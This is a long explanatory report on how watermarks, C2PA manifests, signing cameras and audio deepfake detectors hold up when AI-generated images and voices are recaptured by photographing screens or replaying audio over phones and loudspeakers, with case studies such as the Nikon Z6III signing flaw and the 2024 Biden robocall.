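Blur and noise come from the lens, imperfect focus, hand movement and the sensor. Blur is especially damaging to a faint, fine-grained mark. If the encoder raised one pixel by two brightness levels and lowered its neighbour by two, blur that averaged the pair would cancel the mark completely and leave the picture looking the same. The phone then compresses the photograph when saving it.

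Engineers can train for all of this the way Google trains for crops, by putting a simulated camera between the encoder and the decoder. StegaStamp does this, and so does PIMoG, a 2022 method aimed at photographs of screens. The simulations are fairly simple. *NiMark* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) randomly shifts the four corners of the picture, raises the brightness, adds moiré made from overlapping cosine waves, and adds noise.

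A fixed simulation can only include distortions its designers thought of. *TIACam* (Tanvir, Dasgupta and Zhong, 2026) instead trains a second network to generate them. This network varies the strength of perspective, lighting, blur, noise, compression and moiré, searching for the combinations that most disrupt the network reading the picture, which is in turn trained to withstand them. Limits on each setting keep the distortions physically plausible.

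### How many hidden bits must match

Researchers usually report how well a watermark survives using bit accuracy, the share of hidden bits that the decoder recovers correctly. This figure is easy to misread because a detector has to turn it into a yes-or-no decision about whether the image is watermarked.

Suppose the hidden message has 100 bits and the checking software knows which 100 to expect. It compares them with the bits it reads from the copy and reports a watermark if at least 75 agree. In an unmarked picture each bit agrees by luck half the time, so about 50 will. The probability that 75 or more agree is

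*P = [C(100, 75) + C(100, 76) + … + C(100, 100)] / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00000028*

or about 3 in 10 million, where *C(100, k)* is the number of ways to choose *k* bits out of 100. The same calculation with a different chance per bit gives the share of marked copies that the detector catches:

| Bits read correctly | Share of copies reported as marked |
|---|---|
| 90% | All but about 4 in a million |
| 80% | About 91% |
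| 70% | About 16%, or one in six |
| 50% (no mark left) | About 3 in 10 million |

Detection therefore drops sharply over a narrow range of bit accuracy. If a camera lowers bit accuracy from 90% to 80%, the detector stops detecting one copy in eleven, and if accuracy falls to 70%, it misses most of the rest.

Detection also depends heavily on message length. With only 30 bits, the software would have to require 28 matches to keep false alarms about as rare as with 100 bits. At 90% bit accuracy, it would then catch only 41% of copies, compared with practically all of them for the 100-bit message. Longer messages are harder to hide, though, which limits how many bits a designer can add.

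The calculation also assumes that the software checks for one particular message. If a company gave each picture its own number and compared every upload with a million of those numbers, roughly one unmarked picture in four would match one by chance.

The calculation also treats the bits as independent, so it underestimates both missed watermarks and false alarms. Glare or a bad angle can ruin a whole photograph. If four photographs in five came out perfectly and the fifth were unreadable, with half its bits matching by chance, average bit accuracy would still be 90%, but the detector would miss one copy in five instead of the four in a million that independence implies.

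Gowal and colleagues warn that the bits a decoder reads from unmarked pictures don't behave like fair coin flips, so the real false-alarm rate can be far from the theoretical one. They recommend comparing a picture's score with those of a reference set of unmarked pictures. If *m* of the *n* reference pictures score at least as high, the estimated probability of such a score by chance is (*m* + 1) / (*n* + 1). With 10,000 reference pictures, the estimate can't fall below about 1 in 10,000. Supporting a claimed rate of 3 in 10 million this way would take more than three million reference pictures.

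### Results from real photographs

Tanvir and colleagues photographed more than 300 pictures on monitors with phones and more than 200 prints on paper, and added a large set of screenshots and meme-style crops with cluttered backgrounds. These are the bit accuracies for 100-bit messages:

| Method | Photo of a screen | Photo of a print | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiDDeN | 68.8% | 65.7% | 70.6% |
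| PIMoG | 80.1% | 72.3% | 78.6% |
| StegaStamp | 91.2% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| TIACam | 98.2% | 95.1% | 95.2% |

HiDDeN, an early neural watermark from 2018, was trained to withstand blur, cropping and compression, but not being photographed. Assuming a threshold of 75 bits and independent errors, a detector would find its mark in only about 11% of the screen photographs, compared with about 92% for PIMoG and nearly all for StegaStamp. Training a watermark to withstand photography evidently makes a large difference.

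In this test, StegaStamp did at most a few points better on screenshots than on photographs of screens, and TIACam did worse on screenshots. This seems to be because the screenshots were busy compositions, with the watermarked picture only one part of each. A plain full-size screenshot should damage the watermark much less.

Wu and colleagues got better results from the older methods. When they photographed screens straight on from 30 centimetres, StegaStamp recovered 98.9% of its bits and PIMoG 93.1%. Most of these methods were hiding shorter messages, of about 30 bits, which is easier. Tanvir and colleagues also gave the decoder the entire photograph without first locating the marked picture in it, a step that StegaStamp normally relies on. The angle affected some methods much more than others. At 30 degrees to the side, StegaStamp still recovered 98.7%, but SRWSS fell from 87.6% to 77.0%.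 Both groups were testing these methods as rivals to their own.

StegaStamp is robust, but Google would probably not accept the visible flaws it adds to images. In Gowal and colleagues' study, human raters noticed flaws in its images more often than in those of any other method tested. S2R, a 2026 method from Wu's group, improves this tradeoff. Its average squared pixel error is only about an eighth of StegaStamp's, and it recovered 96.5% of its bits from photographs taken head-on and 93.3% from those taken at an angle.

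The two best scores, from TIACam and NiMark, should be read differently from the others because neither method hides anything in the picture. Both compute a key for each picture in advance from its features and the message, store it, and later recover the message by combining the key with features from the photograph. This makes them closer to fingerprints than to watermarks. They avoid the trade-off between strength and visibility but, like fingerprints, depend on a database of registered pictures. For a company that marks hundreds of millions of items a day, maintaining that database is very different from running an encoder.

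The NiMark watermark recovered 99.5% of a 1,024-bit message from photographs of a screen taken head-on, and at least 98.7% at angles up to 60 degrees and distances up to 60 centimetres. Before reading the message, it passes the photograph through a network that tries to undo the camera's damage. When NiMark wasn't trained for that damage, the share of wrong bits rose from 0.46% to 4.12%. It also worked across three phones and three screens.

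A method of this kind can score perfectly without reading the message from the picture. When Wu and colleagues removed the part of NiMark that ties the key to the picture, its error rate dropped to zero because the key itself contained the message and produced it with any picture. They therefore also tested each key with unrelated pictures, where a sound method should do no better than chance. The complete NiMark got about half the bits wrong, which is chance level.

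TIACam has a subtler weakness. It uses features that reflect a picture's meaning, which a camera barely disturbs, but different pictures can have much the same meaning. Tanvir and colleagues generated 200 pairs of different pictures from identical captions, registered one of each pair, and tried to read the message from the other. They recovered 84% of the bits on average. They present this as evidence that the method can tell the pictures apart, since the right picture gave 100%. Under the 75-bit rule, however, 84 matches counts as a positive, so the wrong picture would usually pass. Raising the threshold to 90 would fix most of this but would miss more photographs. Identical captions are an extreme case, but people illustrating the same news event with the same generator could come close to it.

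None of these experiments tested SynthID. They suggest that a watermark can survive being photographed with a phone if its designers trained it for that and accepted some loss of quality, or if they switched to a database of keys. It is not clear from Google's published tests whether it has done any of this for the version in its products, and the EBU team's failed check is a reason not to assume it has.

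### Visible marks

A camera records a visible mark like any other part of the picture, so a logo in the corner is still legible after perspective distortion, moiré and blur that would prevent a decoder from reading an invisible watermark.

In August 2026 Google let users turn off Gemini's visible watermark. Gizchina's *Google Finally Lets You Remove Gemini's Visible AI Watermark* (2026) reports that the option covers images, videos and music, and that SynthID and the C2PA metadata stay in place. According to Begeek's French-language report *Google autorise la suppression du watermark sur ses créations IA* (2026), the option came first to Gemini and Flow, Google's video tool, with Search to follow.

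Removing the visible logo would matter little if people always shared the original file, because the metadata and SynthID would remain, and both are more informative than a logo. A screenshot removes the metadata, but SynthID will probably still be readable. A photograph of the screen also removes the metadata and may make SynthID unreadable. The logo would reliably survive the photograph, but users can now remove it with a setting.

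The case for Google's decision is that the visible mark was already weak and may not be worth keeping, since honest users resent it and dishonest ones delete it. Gizchina welcomes the option because users no longer have to crop or edit the mark out. A designer preparing a presentation, for example, has an ordinary reason to want a clean picture. Gowal and colleagues regard visible watermarks as ineffective now that software can erase them automatically.

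But removing a mark takes some effort, and most people who pass a picture along aren't trying to deceive anyone. They film a television or photograph a friend's phone and send the result on with the logo still in it. A default mark works in these cases without anyone's cooperation. Google has kept the mark on by default, so pictures from people who never change the setting will still carry it. People who turn it off will make many harmless pictures, but also most of the ones meant to pass as real photographs.

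## A signing camera pointed at a screen: how copying can create false proof

When someone photographs an AI-generated picture on a screen, the photograph lacks the AI company's manifest, and the watermark may be unreadable. A camera that supports Content Credentials also attaches a new manifest, signed with a certificate from a reputable manufacturer, recording that a camera took the picture. That record is true, but a viewer who sees it attached to an AI-generated scene will probably conclude that the scene is real, which makes the copy more convincing than the original.

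### What a signing camera certifies

Leica, Sony, Nikon, Canon and Google have released cameras or phones that can sign photographs. When someone presses the shutter, the device signs the picture and details such as the time, using a key stored in a protected part of its hardware. *Authenticated Camera Capture*, from Stanford research group Starling Lab, compares the signed record to a birth certificate.

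A valid signature supports only the claim that a particular device recorded particular light at a particular time. The light may have come from a street or from a television showing a street. Sony sells cameras that sign their images, and its *Camera Authenticity Solution* acknowledges that a signature alone can't distinguish a real three-dimensional subject from a picture on a good monitor.

Even the narrow statement has weak points. A manifest can include a timestamp from an independent authority, but nothing in the signed data refers to it. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* reports that when one timestamp was replaced with another, validators displayed the new date without a warning. The paper also describes a test on a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro. The phone stores the GPS position in a part of the file that the hash doesn't cover, so that photographers can remove it for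 privacy. After the position was changed, a validator displayed the false location. Someone could therefore present a correctly signed photograph as coming from a different place.

### Whether viewers notice a photograph of a television

In *Scoop*, Liu, Farrukh and colleagues (2025) digitally erased a wallet from a photograph, displayed the altered picture on a television and photographed the screen with a phone. A signing camera taking that second photograph would have authenticated the altered scene.

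They then tested whether people could spot such copies. Each of 43 students at their university saw 16 photographs, half of them originals and half photographed off a large, high-quality television with its frame out of shot. The students classified 50.15% correctly, about what guessing would give. They caught 44% of the recaptures and recognised 56% of the originals. (The paper lists the 56% as a false-positive rate, but it fits the overall score only if it is the share of originals classified correctly.) The researchers had told the students to look for recaptures, so unsuspecting viewers would presumably catch fewer.

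Making these copies takes more work than generating fakes in bulk, because someone has to set up the screen and camera. But Liu and colleagues point out that the equipment can be as simple as a television and a phone on a stand.

### The Nikon Z6III

A fault in a camera's signing process can also create false proof, without a screen. Nikon added Content Credentials to its Z6III camera in a firmware update on 27 August 2025 and promoted them as protection against falsified images. Within days, the photographer Adam Horshack found that the camera would sign pictures it had not taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) traced the fault to the multiple-exposure mode, which merges several frames into one. One of those frames could be an existing file, and the camera did not check whether that file was signed.

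Horshack's first signed picture came from a second camera that had no certificate. The signing camera had contributed only a black frame, but the Content Authenticity Initiative's online checker accepted the result. Horshack later got the camera to sign an AI picture of a pug flying a plane. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the signed picture was an exact digital copy, so it had none of the glare or moiré that can reveal a photograph of a screen.

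Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service. Later that month it told users by email that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch, as Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* also reported. Genuine photographs from those weeks lost their credentials along with the fakes, because the fault had been there from the first day and Nikon could not pick a safe cut-off date.

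The revocation didn't fully work. Suspending the service stopped Nikon from issuing new certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud service, which then deleted the certificate. The usual checking tools also didn't look for revoked certificates by default. When Horshack turned that check on, the fake pictures failed verification. Heise's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* notes that Nikon had no control over these tools.

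*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* dates the revocation itself to November 2025 and reports that more than six months later, Adobe's Inspect tool still showed the signature on an AI picture from Horshack's Z6III as valid. Another approved checker showed it as invalid, but neither tool showed the revocation.

C2PA made this check optional to protect privacy. A checker that looks up a certificate contacts the authority that issued it, so the authority learns that someone is examining a file signed with that certificate. The researchers would prefer a published list of all revoked certificates, which a checker could download without revealing which certificate it was checking, but C2PA's rules forbid such lists. C2PA (2025) recommends storing the certificate's status in the manifest. That helps if the status is recent, but a status recorded at signing would have shown Horshack's certificate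 as valid, because Nikon had not yet revoked it.

### Reversing the signals

Young and colleagues call an attack a "reversal" if it makes AI content appear authentic or authentic content appear to be AI. In their example of the first kind, an attacker strips the AI signals from a synthetic picture, then attaches a manifest, signed with a stolen certificate, that records a camera as the source. A checker with an up-to-date trust list can reject the manifest, but only after someone has noticed and reported the theft.

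Recapture produces the same false impression without a theft. The certificate is genuine and the camera works as designed, so the manufacturer has nothing to revoke. The Nikon fault was easier to deal with in this respect because Nikon could identify the affected certificates.

Real content can also be made to look AI-generated. Some checkers would report a real photograph as AI-generated after a trivial AI edit. A cruder method is to forge a visible mark. Anyone with video-editing software could paste the Sora logo onto real footage, for example of a police officer hitting a protester, and post it as proof that the event never happened.

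A viewer would have little evidence that the logo is false. The footage probably has no manifest, but a real Sora clip usually has none either after it has been through a social platform. Failing to detect a watermark would be no more conclusive. Filming the screen would preserve the forged logo as reliably as a real one.

The person who shot the footage could settle the matter by producing the original file, if the camera had signed it. Young and colleagues consider a signature on the original the only trustworthy protection against claims that a real image is fake. They also describe an attack in which someone gives a real photograph to a generator, gets back a similar synthetic picture, and cites a detector's correct verdict on that picture to cast doubt on the original.

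### When the manifest and the watermark disagree

A checker might catch some false camera records by reading the manifest and the watermark together. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, using 500 images they generated with Stable Diffusion XL, an open image model. They marked every image with Pixel Seal, an invisible 256-bit watermark from Meta, and signed copies with two different manifests. The honest manifest named the model and included the code for media created by a trained algorithm. The misleading one recorded only an edit in a photo program and omitted the code.

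All 500 images with the misleading manifest passed both checks separately. The Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify site displayed one of them as human-edited, with no mention of AI. The site warned only that it did not recognise the issuer, because the researchers had signed with their own test certificate. The same image with the honest manifest appeared as AI-generated.

Their proposed cross-check compares the two results:

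| Valid manifest | AI watermark | Result of the cross-check |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not found | No evidence either way |
| None | Found | Evidence of AI origin, but no record |
| Present | Not found | The manifest is the only evidence |
| Discloses AI | Found | The signals agree |
| Does not mention AI | Found | Contradiction |

The researchers ran it on 3,500 files, seven versions of each of the 500 images, and it classified every one correctly. Of these, 2,000 contained a contradiction, including 1,500 that the researchers had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot before signing. The detector required 75% of the hidden bits to match, and at least 90% matched in all of these altered copies.

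A perfect score is limited evidence here, because the researchers added one known watermark and then looked for it. They did not photograph any screens or test genuine photographs with valid camera manifests, the images that matter most for false accusations. The detector found no mark in the 500 unmarked images, but that result is still compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 0.6%.

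The check as described also recognises only the code for fully generated media. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) lists two more codes, for media that combine AI and other material. The check would need to accept all three, or it would wrongly flag a photo whose photographer had disclosed an AI-filled background.

A contradiction can arise without dishonesty. C2PA's guidance lets software describe a file without a manifest as AI-made if the software knows that it is. But a program that opens a screenshot of an AI picture usually cannot tell. If someone adjusts the contrast and exports the picture with credentials, the new manifest accurately records a human edit. Nemecek and colleagues suggest that C2PA could require programs to look for watermarks before signing. This would catch the problem early, but each program would need access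 to many companies' detectors, and Google's public site prohibits bulk checks.

The cross-check would probably have caught an AI picture signed through the Nikon fault if the picture had a robust watermark, since the camera received an exact digital copy. A photograph of a screen is harder to catch because the watermark may be unreadable. The checker then finds a valid camera manifest and no watermark, as it would for a genuine photograph. Nemecek and colleagues consider this arguably more dangerous than a manifest and watermark that contradict each other.

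### Measuring depth

A camera can also record evidence that the scene was not flat. Scoop, a system by Liu and colleagues, uses a sensor found in some phones that sends out light and times its return to measure the distance to each part of the scene. The phone saves these distances with the photograph's provenance data.

The viewer's software then makes a second depth map by running the photograph through a neural network that estimates how far away everything appears to be. If the photograph shows a street scene on a television, the network estimates a street receding into the distance, while the sensor measures a flat panel a few metres away.

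A flat surface isn't suspicious by itself, because walls and floors are flat. Scoop therefore divides the measured scene into surfaces and looks for each one in the estimated map. If it finds no exact match, it accepts one that covers most of the surface. If that fails, it tries to rotate and shift one shape onto the other. It highlights any surface it still can't match and leaves the viewer to decide what the mismatch means.

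The researchers tested Scoop on 122 scenes, using three televisions, a projector and life-size cardboard cutouts for the recaptures. An iPhone 14 Pro detected 94.81% of the recaptures and a Samsung Galaxy S20 Plus detected 74.03%. The Samsung also raised false alarms on 17.78% of ordinary scenes. The paper gives the iPhone's false-alarm rate as 0.02%, but this must be a mistake, because with about 45 ordinary scenes a single false alarm would be a rate of 2.2%.

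At these rates, most warnings would be false if recaptures were rare. Suppose that one signed photograph in 100 shows a screen. Among 10,000 photographs, the iPhone system would flag about 95 of the 100 recaptures and, at a false-alarm rate of 2.2%, about 220 genuine scenes, so only 30% of its warnings would be correct. For the Samsung, only 4% would be correct. Highlighting the suspicious area for a person to examine is a better use of such a system than rejecting photographs automatically.

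Scoop also has limits. The phones' sensors reach only about eight metres. A photograph of an altered contract on a screen would pass, because a real contract is also flat. A life-size three-dimensional prop might pass too. Liu and colleagues considered also using the recorded time and place, which could expose a supposed Paris street photographed in Ohio. But many pictures don't suggest a particular place, and GPS often fails indoors and is easy to fake.

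Sony already offers a depth check with some of its professional cameras, which record depth along the same optical axis as the picture. Digital Camera World's *Real cameras can actually fight AI fakes using autofocus* links this to the cameras' focusing data. Sony describes the check as highly accurate but gives no error rates. Only subscribers to its paid validation service, which is aimed at news organisations, can run the check, but the public can see the result if a newsroom publishes a link to Sony's report.

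### Secure hardware, security levels and trust lists

Secure hardware keeps a signing key from being copied, and on some devices it also prevents unauthorised programs from using the key. Young and colleagues consider the second protection feasible on current phones, which can detect whether the owner has unlocked the operating system. It is much harder on personal computers, where the owner can usually modify any program, including the one that writes the manifest. Neither protection would have stopped Horshack, who got the camera's own software to sign the wrong picture without extracting the key or breaking the cryptography.

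C2PA has begun to record such differences between devices. Certificates under its conformance programme include a security level based on how well the product protects its key and software. Since version 2.3 (January 2026), device makers can obtain certificates that reflect the conditions in which a device signs offline. A checker could then give less weight to a manifest from a desktop program than to one from a locked-down phone.

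Young and colleagues note that no guidance yet existed on how to show these levels to the public, so platforms may treat the same photograph differently. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* objects that C2PA certifies products largely on the makers' own reports, without examining how the products work. Better inspections might have caught the Nikon fault, but they can't solve recapture, because even a camera with the highest security level will sign a photograph of a television.

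Trust lists have the same limit. They help checkers reject unknown signers, and C2PA can remove a signer after an incident. But the maker of a camera pointed at a screen has done nothing to justify removal.

### Witnesses whose devices sign nothing

Most witnesses film with whatever phone they have, and many phones don't sign their recordings. Young and colleagues warn that as signed media become common, people may start to doubt real recordings that have no credentials, including footage of atrocities. A newsroom or court that ranked evidence by whether it was signed would put an AI video refilmed with a signing camera above genuine footage from an old phone.

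Better devices would help witnesses with some of this. From January 2028, a California law will require makers of new cameras and phones produced for sale in the state to let users add provenance data. The law will not change the phones people already own, and witnesses will still have to turn the option on.

A camera can sign a photograph offline, but without a trusted timestamp the manifest stops validating when the signing certificate expires. C2PA allows someone to add the timestamp later, but only before the certificate expires. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* gives the example of a signed image from Arizona's Secretary of State that passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. A witness who has to hide a phone for a year could lose the credential in the same way.

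Depth checks can also count against honest witnesses. Someone might film footage of a real event on a shop's security monitor because the owner won't release the recording. The depth check would correctly detect a flat screen, but it could not show whether the footage was genuine. An investigator would still need the shop's original recording or other evidence of what happened.

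## A cloned voice played over a telephone or a loudspeaker

A telephone call carries sound and a caller's number, so an audio file loses its manifest as soon as someone plays it into a call. After that, anyone tracing the voice has only the sound and the telephone companies' records. Investigators used both after a robocall imitated President Biden's voice two days before New Hampshire's Democratic primary in January 2024.

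### The New Hampshire robocall

The political consultant Steve Kramer wrote the script and emailed it to an acquaintance, a New Orleans street magician, at 8:57 a.m. on Saturday, 20 January. The FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, later fined Kramer. Its *Forfeiture Order* (2024) reports that the magician used the website of ElevenLabs, a company that sells synthetic speech, and sent back two versions at 10:13 a.m. Kramer's father paid $150 for the work.

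The recording told Democrats to "save your vote for the November election", as if voting in the primary would stop them from voting in the general election. It used the word "malarkey", which Kramer called Biden's signature catchphrase. On Sunday evening a calling service, Voice Broadcasting, made 9,581 calls to play it. Kramer had chosen the caller ID number, which belonged to a former chair of the state Democratic Party who was running a write-in campaign for Biden and spent that evening and the next day correcting the message.

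The telephone network removed much of the sound before any voter heard it. A traditional call samples sound 8,000 times a second, so it cannot carry frequencies above 4,000 hertz, and a program called a codec then compresses the rest. A single channel of CD-quality audio takes about 706 kilobits a second, compared with 64 for a landline call and at most 12.2 for a common mobile codec. A call may pass through several codecs, and an answering machine may compress the sound again.

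### Identifying the generator without a watermark

Within four days, the security company Pindrop had named the generator. *Pindrop Reveals TTS Engine Behind Biden AI Robocall* (Balasubramaniyan, 2024), written by the company's chief executive, describes how its software removed silence, noise and music from a 39-second clip and reduced the rest to telephone quality. The software then scored 155 quarter-second segments from 0 (synthetic) to 1 (authentic). After the first two seconds, the score stayed below 0.3, the company's threshold for a live voice.

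To find the source, Pindrop turned the traces of synthesis in the clip into a numerical profile and compared it with profiles of 122 speech generators. The closest match was ElevenLabs "or a TTS system using similar components" (TTS means text-to-speech), with a stated likelihood of 99%. ElevenLabs' own classifier then gave a likelihood of 84%. That is a little surprising, because Fortune (2024) reported that a moderator on the company's support channel had said the classifier needed the raw file, and everyone outside the scheme had only recordings of the call.

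A month later the magician said publicly that the voice came from ElevenLabs, so Pindrop was right. But this is one success, reported by a company that sells the method, and it depended on Pindrop having samples from the right generator. Researchers at the time were more cautious about other available tools. The computer scientist V.S. Subrahmanian told PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, that he could not recommend any audio deepfake detector.

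### Tracing the caller

Knowing the generator didn't reveal who had ordered the calls, so the investigators turned to the telephone industry's traceback group. It traces a call back through the companies that carried it, using each company's record of who handed it the call. The trail led to Lingo Telecom, the first provider to carry many of the calls, then to a company called Life, then to its sister company Voice Broadcasting, and finally to that company's client, Kramer.

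Falsifying the displayed number does not change the companies' records of their customers, although Kramer had told the magician that it made the call untraceable. On 6 February, 16 days after the calls, the FCC ordered Lingo to stop carrying unlawful robocalls. The magician went public on 23 February, and Kramer admitted responsibility three days later.

American phone networks already have something like signed metadata. Under the STIR/SHAKEN framework, the provider where a call starts signs a statement about the caller's right to use the number. Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) point out in *CallShield* that this signature often disappears when a call crosses older equipment, much as a manifest disappears on upload. The signature also authenticates the provider and doesn't establish who is speaking.

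### How the cases ended

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 for using a false caller ID. The law forbids misleading caller ID with intent to defraud or cause harm, whatever the call contains. The FCC verified 3,000 of the calls, set a base penalty of $1,000 for each and doubled the total because the conduct was so serious. Lingo settled for $1 million and agreed to check its customers more thoroughly.

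In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 criminal charges, 11 of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate, as NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) reported. Kramer never denied making the calls. His defence was that they were a warning about AI, and that the voter suppression law didn't cover the primary because the national party had refused to recognise it. Insurance Journal (2025) called the primary a "meaningless straw poll".

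Three voters and the League of Women Voters also sued. Free Speech For People, which represented the plaintiffs, said the companies settled. Kramer did not take part. In November 2025 the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Order* (2025) adopted a magistrate judge's unopposed recommendation, and the court entered a default judgment. The judgment awarded each voter $7,500 and barred Kramer from repeating the scheme anywhere in the country. Kramer told reporters he would pay neither the $22,500 total nor the fine.

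### Hiding a watermark in speech

If ElevenLabs had put a watermark in the recording, whether the mark came through the call would have depended on where in the sound it was.

An older technique, echo hiding, adds a very quiet copy of the speech, delayed by about a thousandth of a second. One delay stands for 0 and a slightly different delay stands for 1. People hear a single sound, but a program can tell which delay is present by comparing the recording with shifted copies of itself.

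Newer systems train two neural networks together, as SynthID does for pictures. In Meta's AudioSeal, one network uses the speech and a 16-bit message to produce a faint signal that is added to the waveform, and the other estimates, moment by moment, whether that signal is present and what the message is. WavMark makes its changes in a spectrogram, which records how strong each frequency is over time. Timbre repeats its pattern throughout the recording, so part of the recording is enough to recover the message.

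All of these watermarking methods rely on the fact that loud sounds mask fainter ones close to them in time and pitch. Compression programs use the same fact to save space by discarding what people can't hear, so they are most likely to remove the part of a recording where the watermark is hidden.

Telephone codecs alter the audio even more. Many transmit a description of the speaker's vocal tract and the pulses that drive it instead of the waveform, and the receiving phone uses that description to rebuild similar speech. A traditional call also removes the upper half of the frequency range used by AudioSeal, which was designed for sound sampled 16,000 times a second.

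Playing the recording aloud through a small loudspeaker weakens its low frequencies and adds distortion. The room adds reflections, so a detector looking for one faint echo finds dozens. This gets worse farther from the loudspeaker, because the direct sound is about ten times weaker at 5 metres than at half a metre, while the reflections are roughly as loud everywhere in the room.

The microphone adds noise, and the phone's software may then suppress faint sounds it treats as noise. The clocks in the playback and recording devices also run at slightly different speeds. If they differ by 50 parts in a million, a ten-second clip at 16,000 samples a second ends up eight samples out of step, which can affect a detector that needs exact alignment.

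### Tests in real rooms and on computers

Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested nine audio watermarks, most of them against digital distortions. For the physical test they played five marked clips from each system through a laptop's speaker and recorded them with a laptop's microphone at three distances. They also simulated a room by combining the clips with an impulse response, a recording of how a space reacts to a single click. These are the results in their summary:

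| System | Simulated room | Real room, 0.5 m | 2.5 m | 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timbre | Survived | Survived | Survived | Lost |
| WavMark | Survived | Survived | Lost | Lost |
| audiowmark | Survived | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Patchwork | Lost | Survived | Lost | Lost |
| AudioSeal, FSVC, Norm-space, RobustDNN, SilentCipher | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |

The simulation gave the wrong answer for two of the nine systems even at half a metre, which is a reason to be wary of robustness claims based on simulated rooms. (Patchwork is a doubtful case, because elsewhere the paper describes only WavMark and Timbre as holding up.) Changing the microphone or loudspeaker made little difference, but the researchers point out that most of the marks were already unreadable.

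The test used only five clips, which gives 80 bits at each distance for a 16-bit system. Guessing would get about 39% to 61% of them right. Most systems' scores at 2.5 and 5 metres fall in or near that range, so the test is good evidence that the marks were badly damaged, but it can't rank those systems. It didn't include SynthID's audio watermark.

The digital tests were much larger. AudioSeal and Timbre often recovered more than 80% of their bits after noise, MP3 compression or resampling. Removing high frequencies, the distortion most like a telephone call, pushed many systems below 60%, while AudioSeal, Timbre, FSVC and Norm-space stayed above 80%. In *P2Mark* (2025), however, AudioSeal did poorly after the same kind of filtering and after white noise. Different settings could explain this, since removing everything above 4,000 hertz is a very different test from removing everything above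 8,000.

With a 16-bit message, even 80% bit accuracy is too low for reliable detection. A checker that required 14 of the 16 bits to match would wrongly flag about 0.2% of unmarked clips and find only 35% of the marked ones.

Several papers from 2026 test watermarks against neural codecs, which turn speech into a short series of codes and use a neural network to rebuild it. Many existing watermarks degrade badly under this kind of reconstruction, according to *Feature-Aligned Speech Watermarking for Robustness to Reconstruction Distortions* (2026). *CRAW* (2026) trained its watermark against reconstruction. This made the mark more robust but reduced sound quality, which had to be restored by other means. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) instead builds the mark into the speech generator's choice of codes. Detection stayed above 50% in 12 of 14 combinations of speech model and codec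 after eight passes through a codec that the method hadn't been fitted to.

This is real progress on compression. But these were all digital tests, and none of them involved a loudspeaker or a room.

### Why Cinavia survived the cinema

Cinavia, an audio watermark from the American company Verance, has survived loudspeakers, a large room and a cheap microphone in everyday use. Film soundtracks carry the watermark, and it remains in copies that people record with a camcorder in the audience. From 2012 the licence for AACS, the encryption system on Blu-ray discs, required new players to include a detector. A player that detects the cinema watermark in a home copy mutes the sound and displays a message.

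The mark has very little to tell the player, essentially whether the soundtrack came from a cinema or from a commercial disc, and it has a whole film in which to do so. A simple model gives an idea of how much this helps. Suppose that a second of badly recorded sound gives the right value for a bit only 55% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, and that the player takes a majority vote over many seconds:

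| Length of recording | Message | Chance of reading it correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 1 bit | More than 99.9% |
| 20 minutes | 16 bits | About 3% |
| 39 seconds | 1 bit | About 73% |

With 16 bits to carry, each bit gets only 75 of the 1,200 seconds. The 39-second row is the length of the Biden clip, and even a single bit is unreliable there. (The model treats the seconds as independent, which real recordings are not.)

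AI companies could also use a small message, since a listener mostly needs to know that a voice is synthetic, which takes a single bit. They can't rely on long audio, because a scam call or a voice message may last only seconds.

Phones also have no compulsory detector. The AACS licence, which manufacturers had to accept for their players to play commercial discs, required a Cinavia detector, but phone makers need no comparable licence to play calls. People could still avoid Cinavia by watching their copies on a computer with software that didn't look for the mark. Studios could watermark their soundtracks before release, whereas anyone can run an open speech generator that adds no watermark.

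### Detectors that need no mark

Software like Pindrop's looks for small errors that voice generators make. In the Biden clip, the traces of these errors were strongest in phrases with many hissing consonants, such as the "f" in "preference" and "difference". They were also strong in the instruction to press two, but weak in "What a bunch of malarkey", a phrase Biden does use. A forger who builds a script from someone's stock phrases may therefore be harder to catch.

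In *Replay Attacks Against Audio Deepfake Detection*, Müller, Kawa and colleagues (2025) re-recorded genuine and synthetic speech in six languages, using 109 combinations of real loudspeakers and microphones rather than simulation, and collected 132.5 hours of audio. They measured detectors by equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where the share of fakes missed equals the share of genuine recordings wrongly flagged. The best detector's rate rose from 4.7% on the original files to 18.2% on the re-recordings.

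Almost all the extra errors were missed fakes. These are the shares that the best detector classified correctly at its ordinary threshold:

| Speech | Original file | Re-recorded | Re-recorded, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bark (generator) | 82.6% | 40.7% | 56.9% |
| VITS (generator) | 82.2% | 53.4% | 65.8% |
| XTTS v1.1 (generator) | 100% | 66.3% | 76.2% |
| XTTS v2 (generator) | 100% | 59.4% | 73.6% |
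| Genuine speech | 98.3% | 97.7% | 98.6% |

Before retraining, the detector missed about 45% of the re-recorded fakes. In a set of 1,000 recordings with 50 fakes, it would flag about 27 of the fakes and 22 genuine recordings. Adding plain noise to the original files had hardly any effect, so the detector seems to miss fakes because loudspeakers and rooms smear the sound, removing the small flaws it relies on.

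Retraining on speech with simulated echoes brought the equal error rate down to 11.0%. Müller and colleagues took those echoes from the same rooms and equipment they used for testing, so a detector would probably do worse in an unfamiliar room. *ReplayFactor* (2026) reports that, as of November 2026, detectors trained on re-recorded fakes still struggle with generators and devices that were not in their training data.

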